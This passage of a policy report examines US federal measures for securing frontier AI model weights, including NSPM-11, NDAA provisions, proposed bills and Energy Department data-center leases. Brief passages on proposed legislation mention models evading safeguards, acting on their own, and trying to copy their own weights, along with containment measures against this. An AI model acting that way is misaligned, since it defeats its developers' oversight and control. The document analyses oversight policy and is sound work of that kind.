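The list closely matches what several advocates wanted. The Institute for Progress had asked for intelligence agencies to help screen staff and stage test attacks. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted wanted public support for vetting and for protections that companies can't justify commercially. Government vetting could go further than the private checks in the SL5 draft.

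But the text requires agencies only to form partnerships, and everything on the list is optional. An agency could meet this requirement by exchanging threat reports with a few companies. The Institute for Progress wanted developers to accept stricter security in return for government help, but NSPM-11 sets no conditions for that help.

Section 4(c) names only one attack, "malicious distillation", in which a rival collects a model's answers and trains an imitation on them. Guards and shielded racks don't stop this, because the attacker can look like an ordinary customer. A company can look for suspicious use or limit how many questions customers ask, but isolating the training cluster would help only if the company also stopped selling access to the model.

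Trump addressed the memorandum to the director of the FBI, among others, but gave the bureau no task of its own. The memorandum doesn't mention security clearances. Section 4(e) tells intelligence agencies to focus on foreign AI that could threaten the United States. Catching spies who target American labs is a different task, though agencies can share warnings about these spies through the partnerships.

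Section 5(b) starts work on a reserve of outside AI experts who could support the government when it needs them. It has no provision on how to vet them.

**Standards and tests.** The baseline practices in section 5(e) are for national security agencies, although the stated aim is to protect "America's most critical AI systems". Section 5(f) covers methods for checking the "conformity" of high-security AI systems, which requires a standard for them to conform to. NIST had not published its preliminary analysis when Trump signed the memorandum, so agencies may have had a classified or internal standard in mind.

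The agencies don't have to announce when they finish the roadmap or form the partnerships, so a passed deadline doesn't show whether either exists. The baseline practices and test methods should be easier to check, because agencies are expected to publish them under the memorandum, at least in part, after a White House review.

### More copies of the weights

Some of NSPM-11's other provisions could make model weights harder to protect. Agencies must bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. Under section 4(f), they will also exchange models through a system that works across multiple enclaves (separate protected networks).

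The rule against letting a company switch off a military system could have a similar effect. If the model runs in the company's own data center, the company can cut off access. The simplest way for an agency to prevent this is to run its own copy. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements, so vendors may well have to hand over weights they would otherwise have kept in one place.

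A copy of a model in a classified enclave is one more copy to guard, though it may be better protected than the one at the company. The company also loses control over who can access the enclave copy. The memorandum tells agencies to protect AI systems from design through deployment, but it doesn't limit the number of copies or how fast data can leave an enclave.

The memorandum lets agencies keep working with a company that loses its contracts by granting waivers of up to a year for purposes such as testing and sharing threat intelligence. If the Pentagon stopped buying Anthropic's models, for example, it could still warn the company about Chinese hackers. This matters because a stolen frontier model is dangerous whether or not the Pentagon uses it.

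### Changes from Biden's memorandum

NSPM-11 refers generally to "cutting-edge AI technologies" and doesn't mention model weights or Biden's broader term, "critical technical artifacts". It also omits Biden's instructions to map weak points in the AI supply chain and to consider access to AI secrets when reviewing foreign investments, though other laws and orders on foreign investment remain in force.

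Trump's offer to companies is more specific than Biden's promise of appropriate help. It includes staff vetting, joint research and better protection for data centers. Of the two presidents' memorandums, only NSPM-11 includes plans for high-security computing facilities in its public text.

Horowitz, who worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change between them. That is a fair description of their approach to companies, since both rely on voluntary cooperation and let developers refuse help.

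The classified parts may differ more. NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which may include Biden's classified annex, and provides for a new annex within 90 days.

| Fact | Executive Order 14409 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Test new models, defend networks, coordinate repairs to software | Buy and test AI, plan facilities, help companies with security |
| Facilities covered | Government and critical infrastructure networks | Government AI facilities; commercial data centers through voluntary partnerships |
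| Attacker assumed | Adversaries and criminals, with no stated skill | Adversaries, with no stated skill |
| Isolation | No requirement | No requirement in the public text |
| Staff | Insider-risk rules for the government's access to models | Optional help with vetting; nothing on clearances |
| Binding force | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers | Binds agencies; reaches vendors through contracts |
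| Money and deadlines | No new money; main tasks due in 30 and 60 days | No new money; main security tasks due in 90 and 120 days |

### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework for reviewing models was due on August 1. A White House official said two days later that the administration had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft.

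The administration didn't publish the framework, although the order doesn't classify it as it does the tests and the threshold. The official told Axios that the government doesn't have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified.

On August 4, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended along with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to unnamed sources cited in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from accounts like these.

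Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, also from unnamed sources, that during the review the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could access them and detailed logs of who did. If this is accurate, the framework has the most concrete protection for frontier models of any federal policy since Biden's order on federal sites. But it isn't clear whether "employees" means the government's staff, the company's or both. The order's security requirements apply to the government's access, which suggests the rules are mainly for officials.

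Even on the broader reading, the rules would protect a model for only a short time. Suppose a model takes three months to train, spends 30 days in review and remains worth stealing for a year afterward. The rules would cover 30 of those 485 days, or about 6%. Companies were also reportedly encouraged to submit models nearly ready for release, so the review would do little to protect models during training.

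| Claim about the framework | Basis |
|---|---|
| Participation is voluntary, and access lasts up to 30 days | Text of the order |
| The NSA director decides which models are covered, using a classified threshold | Text of the order |
| It was complete by August 1 | A White House official, unnamed, speaking to Axios |
| It applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks | Unnamed sources |
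| Models under review sit in high-security environments with access logs | Unnamed sources |

Open models appear to be exempt, but Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering including them. Prerelease review would make some sense for open models, because nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

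The secrecy could also keep companies from taking part. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the meeting wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secret framework favors the large companies that have seen the rules. By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

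In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as part of a self-regulatory approach.

### Whether the review amounts to licensing

The order explicitly rejects a licensing system, under which a company could not release a model without permission. Critics argued that the administration's actions over the next few weeks created one anyway.

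On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice everyone lost access to the models. They were unavailable for 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026). Forlini reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned.

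Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company said publicly that the government had requested this. In July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The Center for American Progress concludes that these steps together amount to licensing, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its product for weeks can't freely refuse the next request. People with very different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says events had confirmed an earlier warning that the order would lead to involuntary preapproval. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result could be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

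De Mooy accepts that the government should review models with advanced hacking abilities, as it has reviewed other technologies with military uses for decades. She objects that companies can't predict the outcome. Export rules have long included published thresholds, such as the strength of encryption, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. She wants something similar for AI, along with written reasons, a right of appeal and automatic release if the government misses its deadline.

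Calling this licensing also poses a legal difficulty. Just Security argues that the president would need authority from Congress for a mandatory system and that the order doesn't invoke any. But section 3(c) limits only section 3 of the order. Commerce's power over exports comes from elsewhere, so the administration can comply with the clause and still block a release.

The Anthropic case is weak evidence that companies face punishment for refusing a review, because the framework didn't exist yet and the stated concern was security. Ferren expects the leading labs to participate voluntarily, if only to avoid stricter regulation later. The record supports the narrower claim that the administration can delay a release when it wants to and that every frontier developer knows this.

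That also gives the government some leverage over security. It could make it easier for companies to release models quickly if they protect their weights against state hackers. Nothing in the order or the framework's reported contents does this. Export controls can make it illegal to give a foreigner access to a model, but they don't make the weights harder to steal.

### Where outside assessments differ

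The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, was far more critical of NSPM-11 than the CFR experts. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights while pushing agencies to adopt AI faster. Horowitz thinks the memorandum's emphasis on human accountability would be a meaningful step if officials took it seriously, but he questions whether people will trust this White House to do so. He also asks how the country benefits from depriving itself of a leading AI company's technology.

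Nguyen, a former NSA official, is more optimistic. He describes the memorandum as a way for the government to manage its dependence on technology it neither built nor owns. Agencies would test models themselves, work with rival vendors and write their own conditions into contracts. But he thinks Congress, not the executive branch, should set the limits on domestic surveillance.

The experts also disagree about how much to trust the NSA with the classified tests. Nguyen thinks their success will depend on honest cooperation between labs and officials, and on whether the tests can keep up with models that change every few months. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Chris McGuire, also at CFR, criticized the unpublished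 framework on X, saying that secret, voluntary rules were no way to regulate such an important technology.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while agencies still make the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Using independent assessors would take time in a review that lasts at most 30 days, and it would give one more group access to an unreleased model. The federation expects the added burden to be manageable because these centers already have secure facilities and technical staff.

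## What Congress enacted and proposed

The June 2026 order and memorandum let AI developers refuse both testing and help with security. Congress had already gone further in one respect with a December 2025 law that requires the Pentagon to write security rules for its AI suppliers. Those rules can cover model weights and training methods. Later bills would require more, but by early December 2026 there was no sign that any had become law.

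### Security rules for the Pentagon's suppliers

President Trump signed the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 on December 18, 2025 (White House, *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law*, 2025). Section 1513 orders the secretary of defense to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI that the department acquires (text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025; see also Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

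The framework must address counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data. It must also address insider threats, but that clause mentions only the Defense Department's workforce. If an engineer at an AI company copied a model's weights, only the more general language on theft would clearly apply.

Section 1513 is vague about the attackers. One paragraph is headed "Highly capable cyber threat actors", but its text uses "highly capable" to describe the AI systems that need the most protection. The section names no country and does not specify the attackers' budget or skill level.

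For the most capable AI systems, the strictest rules must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the government computers used for intelligence, military command and classified information. That is a high standard for a commercial company, but it doesn't amount to SL5 or require an air gap. Azure Government Secret, for example, has no air gap.

The law covers more potential espionage targets than the lease terms in Biden's order on federal sites did. It defines AI technology to include source code, model weights, details of training methods, the data used in development, and software for testing whether a system is trustworthy.

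A "covered entity" is any organization with a Defense Department contract or other agreement under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts this technology. The definition sets no minimum contract size, so it could cover a small startup as well as OpenAI or Microsoft.

To enforce the framework, the secretary must amend the Pentagon's purchasing rulebook, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, "or take other similar action". Officials would then put the new terms into contracts. A company that broke them could lose its contract, and one that knowingly lied about complying could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. New purchasing rules normally apply only to later contracts, so the Pentagon might have to renegotiate existing ones.

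The framework must, as far as possible, build on NIST's security publications and the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors (CMMC). In *CMMC for AI*, the lawyer Ferraro calls the provision "an important first". The Institute for Progress had wanted CMMC's top level for its proposed compute zones.

The secretary also has to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefits of better security. Officials could use this test to reject an air gap because it would delay a new model, or to justify one if they thought theft would do more damage than the delay.

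Congress required a status update to its defense committees within 180 days, by June 16, 2026, but set no deadline for finishing the framework. The Pentagon could have met the June deadline by reporting that the work was still under way, and it didn't have to publish the update. By early December there was no public sign of a finished framework or new contract terms.

### When a contract reaches the training cluster

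Section 1513's rules apply to AI that the Pentagon acquires, so they mostly attach security conditions to the product rather than to the company that sells it. How much of a company the rules cover therefore depends on what the Pentagon is buying.

| What the Pentagon buys | Who has to follow the rules | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or further training of an existing one | The developer | The computers used for that work, including a training cluster |
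| A finished commercial model, directly from its developer | The developer | The delivered copy; arguably also the developer's own copies and methods |
| A commercial model hosted by a cloud company | The cloud company; the developer only if it has its own agreement with the Pentagon | The servers that host the model |
| Nothing yet, because the model is still in training for commercial customers | Nobody | Nothing |

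The second row is the hardest case. Suppose a company trains Model A for the public, sells the Pentagon a copy, and then uses the same cluster to train Model B. Under the contract, the company only deploys Model A. Under a narrow reading, the law would therefore cover the delivered copy and the machines that run it, and the company could decide for itself how to secure its training cluster.

Under a broader reading, the company might have to protect the original weights of Model A and the methods behind it wherever it keeps them, because the law's definition of the technology includes "all associated components" involved in a system's development. But under the law, requirements should also be "narrowly tailored" to what each company develops, deploys, stores or hosts. The Pentagon will probably have to settle the question when it writes the contract terms.

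Neither reading covers Model B until the Pentagon acquires it, although it may be the model a foreign state most wants. If Model A's weights were still on the same cluster, the guards and access controls protecting them would incidentally give Model B some protection too.

Congress could avoid the problem by applying the condition to the whole company. In a 2018 law, it barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei equipment in their own systems, even if they use it only for non-government work. A similar law for AI could require any company that wants a Pentagon contract to protect all its frontier models, including those still in training. A company could still avoid the rule by giving up its government business.

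### The AI security playbook

In June 2025, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). The bill would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting very capable AI from theft by states and other well-funded attackers. The playbook would have covered weak points in data centers and AI companies, ways to detect and stop attacks, and the information that would most help a thief.

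The bill would also have directed the NSA to identify the levels of security, "if any", that would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing advanced AI. The NSA would then have had to describe a "hypothetical initiative" to build such AI in a "highly secure governmental environment", covering model weights, access controls, security clearances, counterespionage and emergency plans.

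Many of these topics also appear in Aschenbrenner's security list. But the bill would only have required the NSA to describe a project, and did not authorize or fund one. The bill also specified that its passage on security levels did not authorize or require any regulation.

The House bill is also better evidence of the advocates' influence than the AI Action Plan. It would have required the NSA to work with a federally funded research center that had studied how to protect AI models from nation-states. The bill doesn't name RAND, but few other organizations would have qualified.

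The House's intelligence authorization bill, *H.R. 5167* (2025), included a version of the playbook as section 411. In November, Senators Young and Kelly introduced the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), which replaced the playbook with security guidance and left out the government-built system. A much shorter text became law in December as section 6601 of the NDAA, in the part that authorizes intelligence programs. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) published the section's wording.

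| Issue | House bill, June 2025 | Senate bill, November 2025 | Section 6601, enacted December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Theft by states and other well-funded attackers | Theft or sabotage by foreign attackers | Theft or sabotage by states |
| Model weights | Named | Named | Not named |
| Staff vetting | Part of the hypothetical government project | Part of the guidance | Not mentioned |
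| AI built by the government | NSA describes a hypothetical project | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |
| Duties for AI companies | None | None | None |

Section 6601 requires the NSA director to find weaknesses specific to advanced AI and to identify the parts of the supply chain or development process that would most help a hostile state. The director "shall publish" the resulting guidance but may share it in classified or unclassified form. Companies can collaborate voluntarily, and the NSA can lend them computing power for work on model security.

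The enacted version could still be useful, especially if the NSA tells companies about attack methods it knows only from intelligence. But the law doesn't require the guidance to cover staff vetting, which many advocates consider essential. It also doesn't set a deadline, so Congress can't easily say the NSA is late.

| Fact | Section 1513 | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Write security rules and put them into contracts | Write and share guidance |
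| Facilities covered | Those where contractors develop, run, store or host AI acquired by the Pentagon | None in particular; the AI supply chain and development process |
| Attacker assumed | "Cyber threat actors", with no stated skill or budget | States, with no stated skill or budget |
| Isolation | No requirement | No requirement |
| Staff | Insider risks and training for Defense Department staff | No provisions |
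| Binding force | Binds the secretary; would bind contractors through contract terms | Binds the NSA director; voluntary for companies |
| Money and deadlines | No money; only a status update, due in 180 days | No money and no deadline |

### The steering committee and other enacted provisions

Section 1535 of the same law creates an AI Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee is supposed to shape the department's strategy for advanced AI, study how the technology is developing, and determine the resources needed. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* also lists general AI and transformative capabilities among the committee's subjects.

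The steering committee is probably the closest Congress has come in public law to planning for AGI. Its members could conclude that the country needs a secure government training site and estimate the cost, but building one would require further decisions by the Pentagon and money from Congress.

Section 1534 requires a task force to develop AI "sandboxes", which are isolated, controlled computing environments where the military can experiment with, train and develop AI. The research service doesn't describe them as a defense against foreign spies. An isolated test system can be useful for trying out software safely, but it may have only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed for frontier training.

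Some of the law's provisions for intelligence agencies could increase the number of copies of model weights that need protection. Section 6602 directs the agencies to adopt policies that promote sharing AI components with each other, including the weights of models they have bought. Sharing must be consistent with protecting intelligence sources and methods, but that condition protects the agencies' secrets more than model developers' secrets. Section 6603 requires standards for secure computers on which agencies can test models before buying them.

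An early draft of the NDAA would have done more for developers. GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists a public-private partnership to protect highly capable AI systems. The enacted law's cyber and AI title has no separate section for such a partnership, though section 1513 directs the secretary to seek help from industry and academia in writing the framework. President Trump ordered similar partnerships six months later in NSPM-11, but a later president could end them without Congress.

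### The October 2026 bill on Pentagon contractors

In October 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would apply to companies with Defense Department AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions. The defense secretary would have 180 days to issue the reporting rules.

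The companies would have to tell the Pentagon about:

- their security policies and practices
- who has access to the model weights and to training
- unauthorized access, theft or sabotage involving their data or models
- cases where a model evaded safeguards or took worrying actions on its own.

They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report serious flaws in a model or worrying behavior within seven days of learning that the problem was serious. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their earlier information was still accurate and complete.

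This bill comes much closer than section 1513 to placing conditions on the company itself. A report on who has access to model weights and training could reveal that thousands of employees can reach the weights, even if the copy on the Pentagon's network is very well protected. The report could also cover models the Pentagon hasn't bought, depending on the final rules.

However, the bill would only require companies to report on their security, not improve it. Its security guidance is voluntary, so a company could truthfully report weak protection every 90 days without breaking the law. The Pentagon might then press the company to improve, or it might buy from another one. The reports would also be a new target for spies, who could use a list of everyone with access to a company's weights to decide whom to recruit.

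The $100 million threshold could be hard to apply. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. All four contracts would meet the threshold if it applies to their maximum value, but some might not if it applies to money actually spent.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows a bigger weakness in the bill, which covers a company only while the government is its customer. In May 2026 the department announced AI agreements with eight companies but left Anthropic out. If Anthropic's remaining Pentagon contracts ended, the bill would no longer cover it, even though its weights would be just as valuable to China.

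Vincent described the bill as a proposal on October 8, and by early December there was no sign that either chamber had passed it. It might have a better chance of passing as part of a defense authorization bill, as happened with the NSA guidance.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would cover large AI developers whether or not they sell to the government. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House with four other members on July 23, 2026. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Obernolte's office describes requirements that vary with a developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The act would also replace state rules on these subjects with one national standard.

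In the bill text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the part most relevant to the security of AI development is the definition of a "critical safety incident". The definition includes gaining unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifying them or stealing them, so it covers both sabotage and theft. It also includes loss of control of the model.

Reporting a theft could warn other companies that the same attackers may target them, though it wouldn't recover the weights. It could also give Congress better evidence of how often thefts happen, which matters because much of the case for stronger security now rests on secret intelligence and unnamed sources. But companies can report only the thefts they discover, and the most capable states are the most likely to avoid detection.

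The bill could also lead to preventive measures. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, describes a new under secretary of commerce for AI security who would set minimum requirements for developers' risk frameworks. If those requirements included protecting model weights against states, they could apply to commercial training clusters. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules and would license the organizations that check developers' compliance.

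A June draft that preceded the bill would have had the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, audit the measures that protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The audit could have shown how close companies are to SL3 or SL4 without relying on their own descriptions.

In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, asked for added language on containment, meaning measures that stop an AI model from acting outside the systems its developer has set aside for it. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that he made the request after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. He also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September.

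Some of the same equipment can both contain a model and protect it from theft. For example, a hardware limit on outgoing data slows down both a model trying to copy its own weights and a hacker trying to steal them. But containment rules wouldn't necessarily do much about a bribed employee or tampered chips. Their value against spies would depend on whether Congress wrote them to address threats from people as well as from models.

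LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's last action as its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. As of early December, there was no sign that the House had passed it.

### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

The next NDAA was still unfinished. The House passed its version 216–212 on July 22, 2026, mostly along party lines. Democrats objected mainly to the war in Iran (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans had also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill to the NDAA before sending it to the Senate.

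The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version 18–9, but the full Senate didn't take it up. A vote to begin debate failed on July 14, with 50 senators in favor and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The motion needed 60 votes. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the committee's version. In November, *Defense, 2027*, a summary by Senate appropriators, still referred to the act by its Senate bill number.

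A House subcommittee's draft, *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and a Defense Department program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The reporting program could help the Pentagon find weaknesses in the systems it uses, but faster deployment could put copies of the models' weights in more places before anyone has secured them.

Members of Congress also proposed exceptions to antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Representative Latta offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that would let companies exchange information about certain AI security risks and coordinate strategies for reducing them, including some kinds of delay. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defense bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, September 2026).

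An antitrust exemption could ease the competitive pressure that discourages companies from investing in security. If the leading companies could legally agree to accept the same delay, each would lose less by accepting it. But the exemption wouldn't make them agree, and they could use talks about security to protect themselves from new competitors.

The Senate's pending intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2027 would give the NSA's AI Security Center additional functions and requirements. Because the center is already responsible for helping to protect AI, the bill could expand the guidance program from section 6601.

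### Whether Congress has approved a national AGI project

No public law authorizes or funds a national project to build AGI, two years after the US-China Commission asked for one. The House came closest to the subject when it referred to a hypothetical system built by the government, but the enacted NSA provision doesn't include that reference.

Congress has funded government work on AI for science. The budget law of July 2025 requires the Energy Department to work with its laboratories and industry to prepare scientific data for AI, as MeriTalk's *Reconciliation Package Pours Billions Into AI, Cyber Programs* describes. The aim is to help create "self-improving" models for science and engineering. The law connects these models with new energy technologies and sets no goal of building AGI, though "self-improving" can sound like Aschenbrenner's automated AI researchers.

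A secret program is harder to rule out. In its *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, the Senate Intelligence Committee says that a classified schedule sets spending limits for intelligence programs and "has the status of law". Congress could have authorized secret AI research, or even a small training site, without mentioning it in the public text, though a project as large as the one Aschenbrenner describes would be much harder to hide.

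## What has been built, leased and funded

Congress has not approved a national AGI project, but since 2025 the Energy Department and the armed forces have offered federal land to private companies for AI data centers. The largest project is in Ohio, where OpenAI plans to use about 8 gigawatts of computing, partly to train frontier models. The public announcements about it contain no requirement to protect model weights. The government's classified computers have stricter security, but the frontier models known to run on them were trained elsewhere by companies.

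### Five Energy Department sites

In April 2025 the Department of Energy asked companies how they would use 16 of its sites. In July it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It invited bids for all four that fall. Perkins Coie puts the deadlines between November 7, 2025, and January 30, 2026. The largest project then went to a fifth site, Portsmouth in Ohio.

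| Site | Planned size | Developer | Tenant | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | About 8 gigawatts of computing | SB Energy, which will own the data center | OpenAI, for 20 years | 10 gigawatts of new generation, 9.2 of it from gas | Groundbreaking in March 2026; first 800 megawatts expected in 2028 |
| Paducah | 1.8 gigawatts, about 1.2 of it for computing | Brookfield | None announced | 2 gigawatts of gas and up to 2.6 of battery storage | Developer chosen in July 2026; completion expected in 2031 or 2032 |
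| Savannah River | 1 gigawatt | Amentum | None announced | About 2 gigawatts, first from gas and later nuclear | Lease talks announced in July 2026 |
| Idaho | Not announced | None announced by October 2026 | None announced | Not announced | Applications were due in November 2025 |
| Oak Ridge | 245 acres on offer | None | None | Left to the bidders | Department turned down all bids for now |

One gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes, according to an industry rule of thumb reported in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

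### Portsmouth

The Portsmouth project is at a former uranium enrichment plant. Its developer, SB Energy, belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). Japan is providing $33.3 billion for the gas plants as part of a trade deal. Officials broke ground on March 20, 2026, according to the department's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026), but the project had no announced tenant until August.

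OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would rent about 8 gigawatts for "frontier training and growing demand for our products". If each AI chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network, the first 800 megawatts could run about 400,000 chips and the full site about 4 million. By comparison, the Colossus cluster in Memphis had about 230,000 chips in July 2025.

It is unclear how much of this computing will be on federal land. OpenAI describes the site as a mix of private land and cleaned-up land that the department controls. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) found that a federal permitting website listed two data center buildings on about 1,300 acres of private land next to the department's site. If the chips that train a model are in those buildings, security terms in a federal land lease might not apply to them.

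Most of the project still depends on permits, power and financing. The first gas plant would supply only about 2 of the planned 9.2 gigawatts, and construction was due to start in early 2027. Later phases also need a new transmission line of about 50 miles. In July 2026 Ohio's environmental agency found a water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information.

OpenAI starts paying rent only as each part of the data center is finished. To help SB Energy borrow before then, Nvidia agreed to cover certain losses on the first 4.25 gigawatts, up to $105 billion, if OpenAI can't pay its rent. Nvidia could take over a lease or help find another tenant. This arrangement may give lenders a reason to prefer an ordinary design, because a building made for one company's isolated network could be harder to rent to someone else.

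### Paducah, Savannah River and Oak Ridge

At Paducah, the investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate the data center, and the energy company NextEra will build the power plant. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and gives 2031 as the expected completion date. Tamborrino's *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (2026) gives 2032 as the completion date and reports that about 1.2 gigawatts would go to computing.

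The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, is handling Savannah River and has chosen the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease. The selection is not a final award (NNSA, 2026), and the project must still pass "safety and security evaluations", which the agency does not describe. In October 2026, *Can the Grid Keep Up With AI?* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) counted named partners at two of the four original sites, leaving out Idaho and Oak Ridge.

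Oak Ridge had seemed a natural choice because it has a national laboratory and was part of the Manhattan Project. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department received bids but turned them down for now. A spokesman said the department would concentrate on completing and signing the leases for Portsmouth and Paducah. He gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

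The government is mostly providing land rather than money. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* describes the Oak Ridge leases as "solely funded by the applicants". Developers could apply for federal energy loans. The public figures don't show how much anyone will spend on protecting models.

### Security terms in the Oak Ridge request

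The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) is the most detailed public evidence of what the department wanted from its tenants. It led to no lease, and the terms at other sites may differ. It required each bidder to submit a security plan covering "cyber, physical, supply chain, and other security risks". The department would refine the winner's plan with them "based on existing standards".

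No standard for AI data centers existed in the fall of 2025, so a company could have proposed an ordinary commercial standard. The instructions for the security plan don't mention model weights, an air gap or a particular attacker. Biden's revoked order, by contrast, would have required leases to include standards for protecting weights.

Security also counted for little in ranking bids. The department judged bids on five factors and gave the most weight to what the government would receive and whether the bidder could pay. It gave the least weight to the project description and the "project plan". The security plan was one of the project plan's 17 parts.

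The Department of Energy gave no percentages, but an example shows how small the effect could be. Suppose the two leading factors count for 30% each, the bidder's experience for 20%, and the last two for 10% each. If all 17 parts of the project plan count equally, security is worth about 0.6% of the total score:

10% ÷ 17 ≈ 0.6%.

The department could also reject a bidder or end a lease if it found a serious security risk that the company couldn't reduce enough. But the request doesn't specify which weaknesses would be serious enough, so a company with good protection against criminals but poor protection against foreign governments might have passed.

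The rules on foreign ownership were much more specific. A bidder had to be organized under US law and have majority American ownership and control. The department would check every project for foreign influence before choosing a winner and throughout the lease, and it could order a company to remove a person or business from the project. Companies could not appeal its decisions.

The possible lease clauses go further and would require a tenant to give advance notice of new directors and of certain loans, investors and technology deals linked to countries of concern. The tenant would also have to report equipment that runs code written in such a country, or that someone from there could access remotely after delivery. These clauses could block some routes for spies, but would not stop insiders without foreign ties.

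The ownership rule at Oak Ridge was not a general policy. A few months after setting it, the department announced its largest AI project, at Portsmouth, with SB Energy as the developer. SoftBank is Japanese, so SB Energy might not have qualified to bid at Oak Ridge, a much smaller site. Japan is an ally, though, and Japanese investment is very different from Chinese control of a data center.

| Fact | The Oak Ridge request |
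|---|---|
| Government's role | Lease land, check bidders, help refine their security plans |
| Facilities covered | AI data centers and power plants on two sites |
| Attacker assumed | None in the security plan; the ownership rules address foreign influence |
| Isolation | No requirement in the security plan |
| Staff | Department can exclude people over foreign influence; no general vetting standard |
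| Binding force | Would have bound tenants through leases; the department signed none |
| Money and deadlines | Applicants pay; bids due December 1, 2025 |

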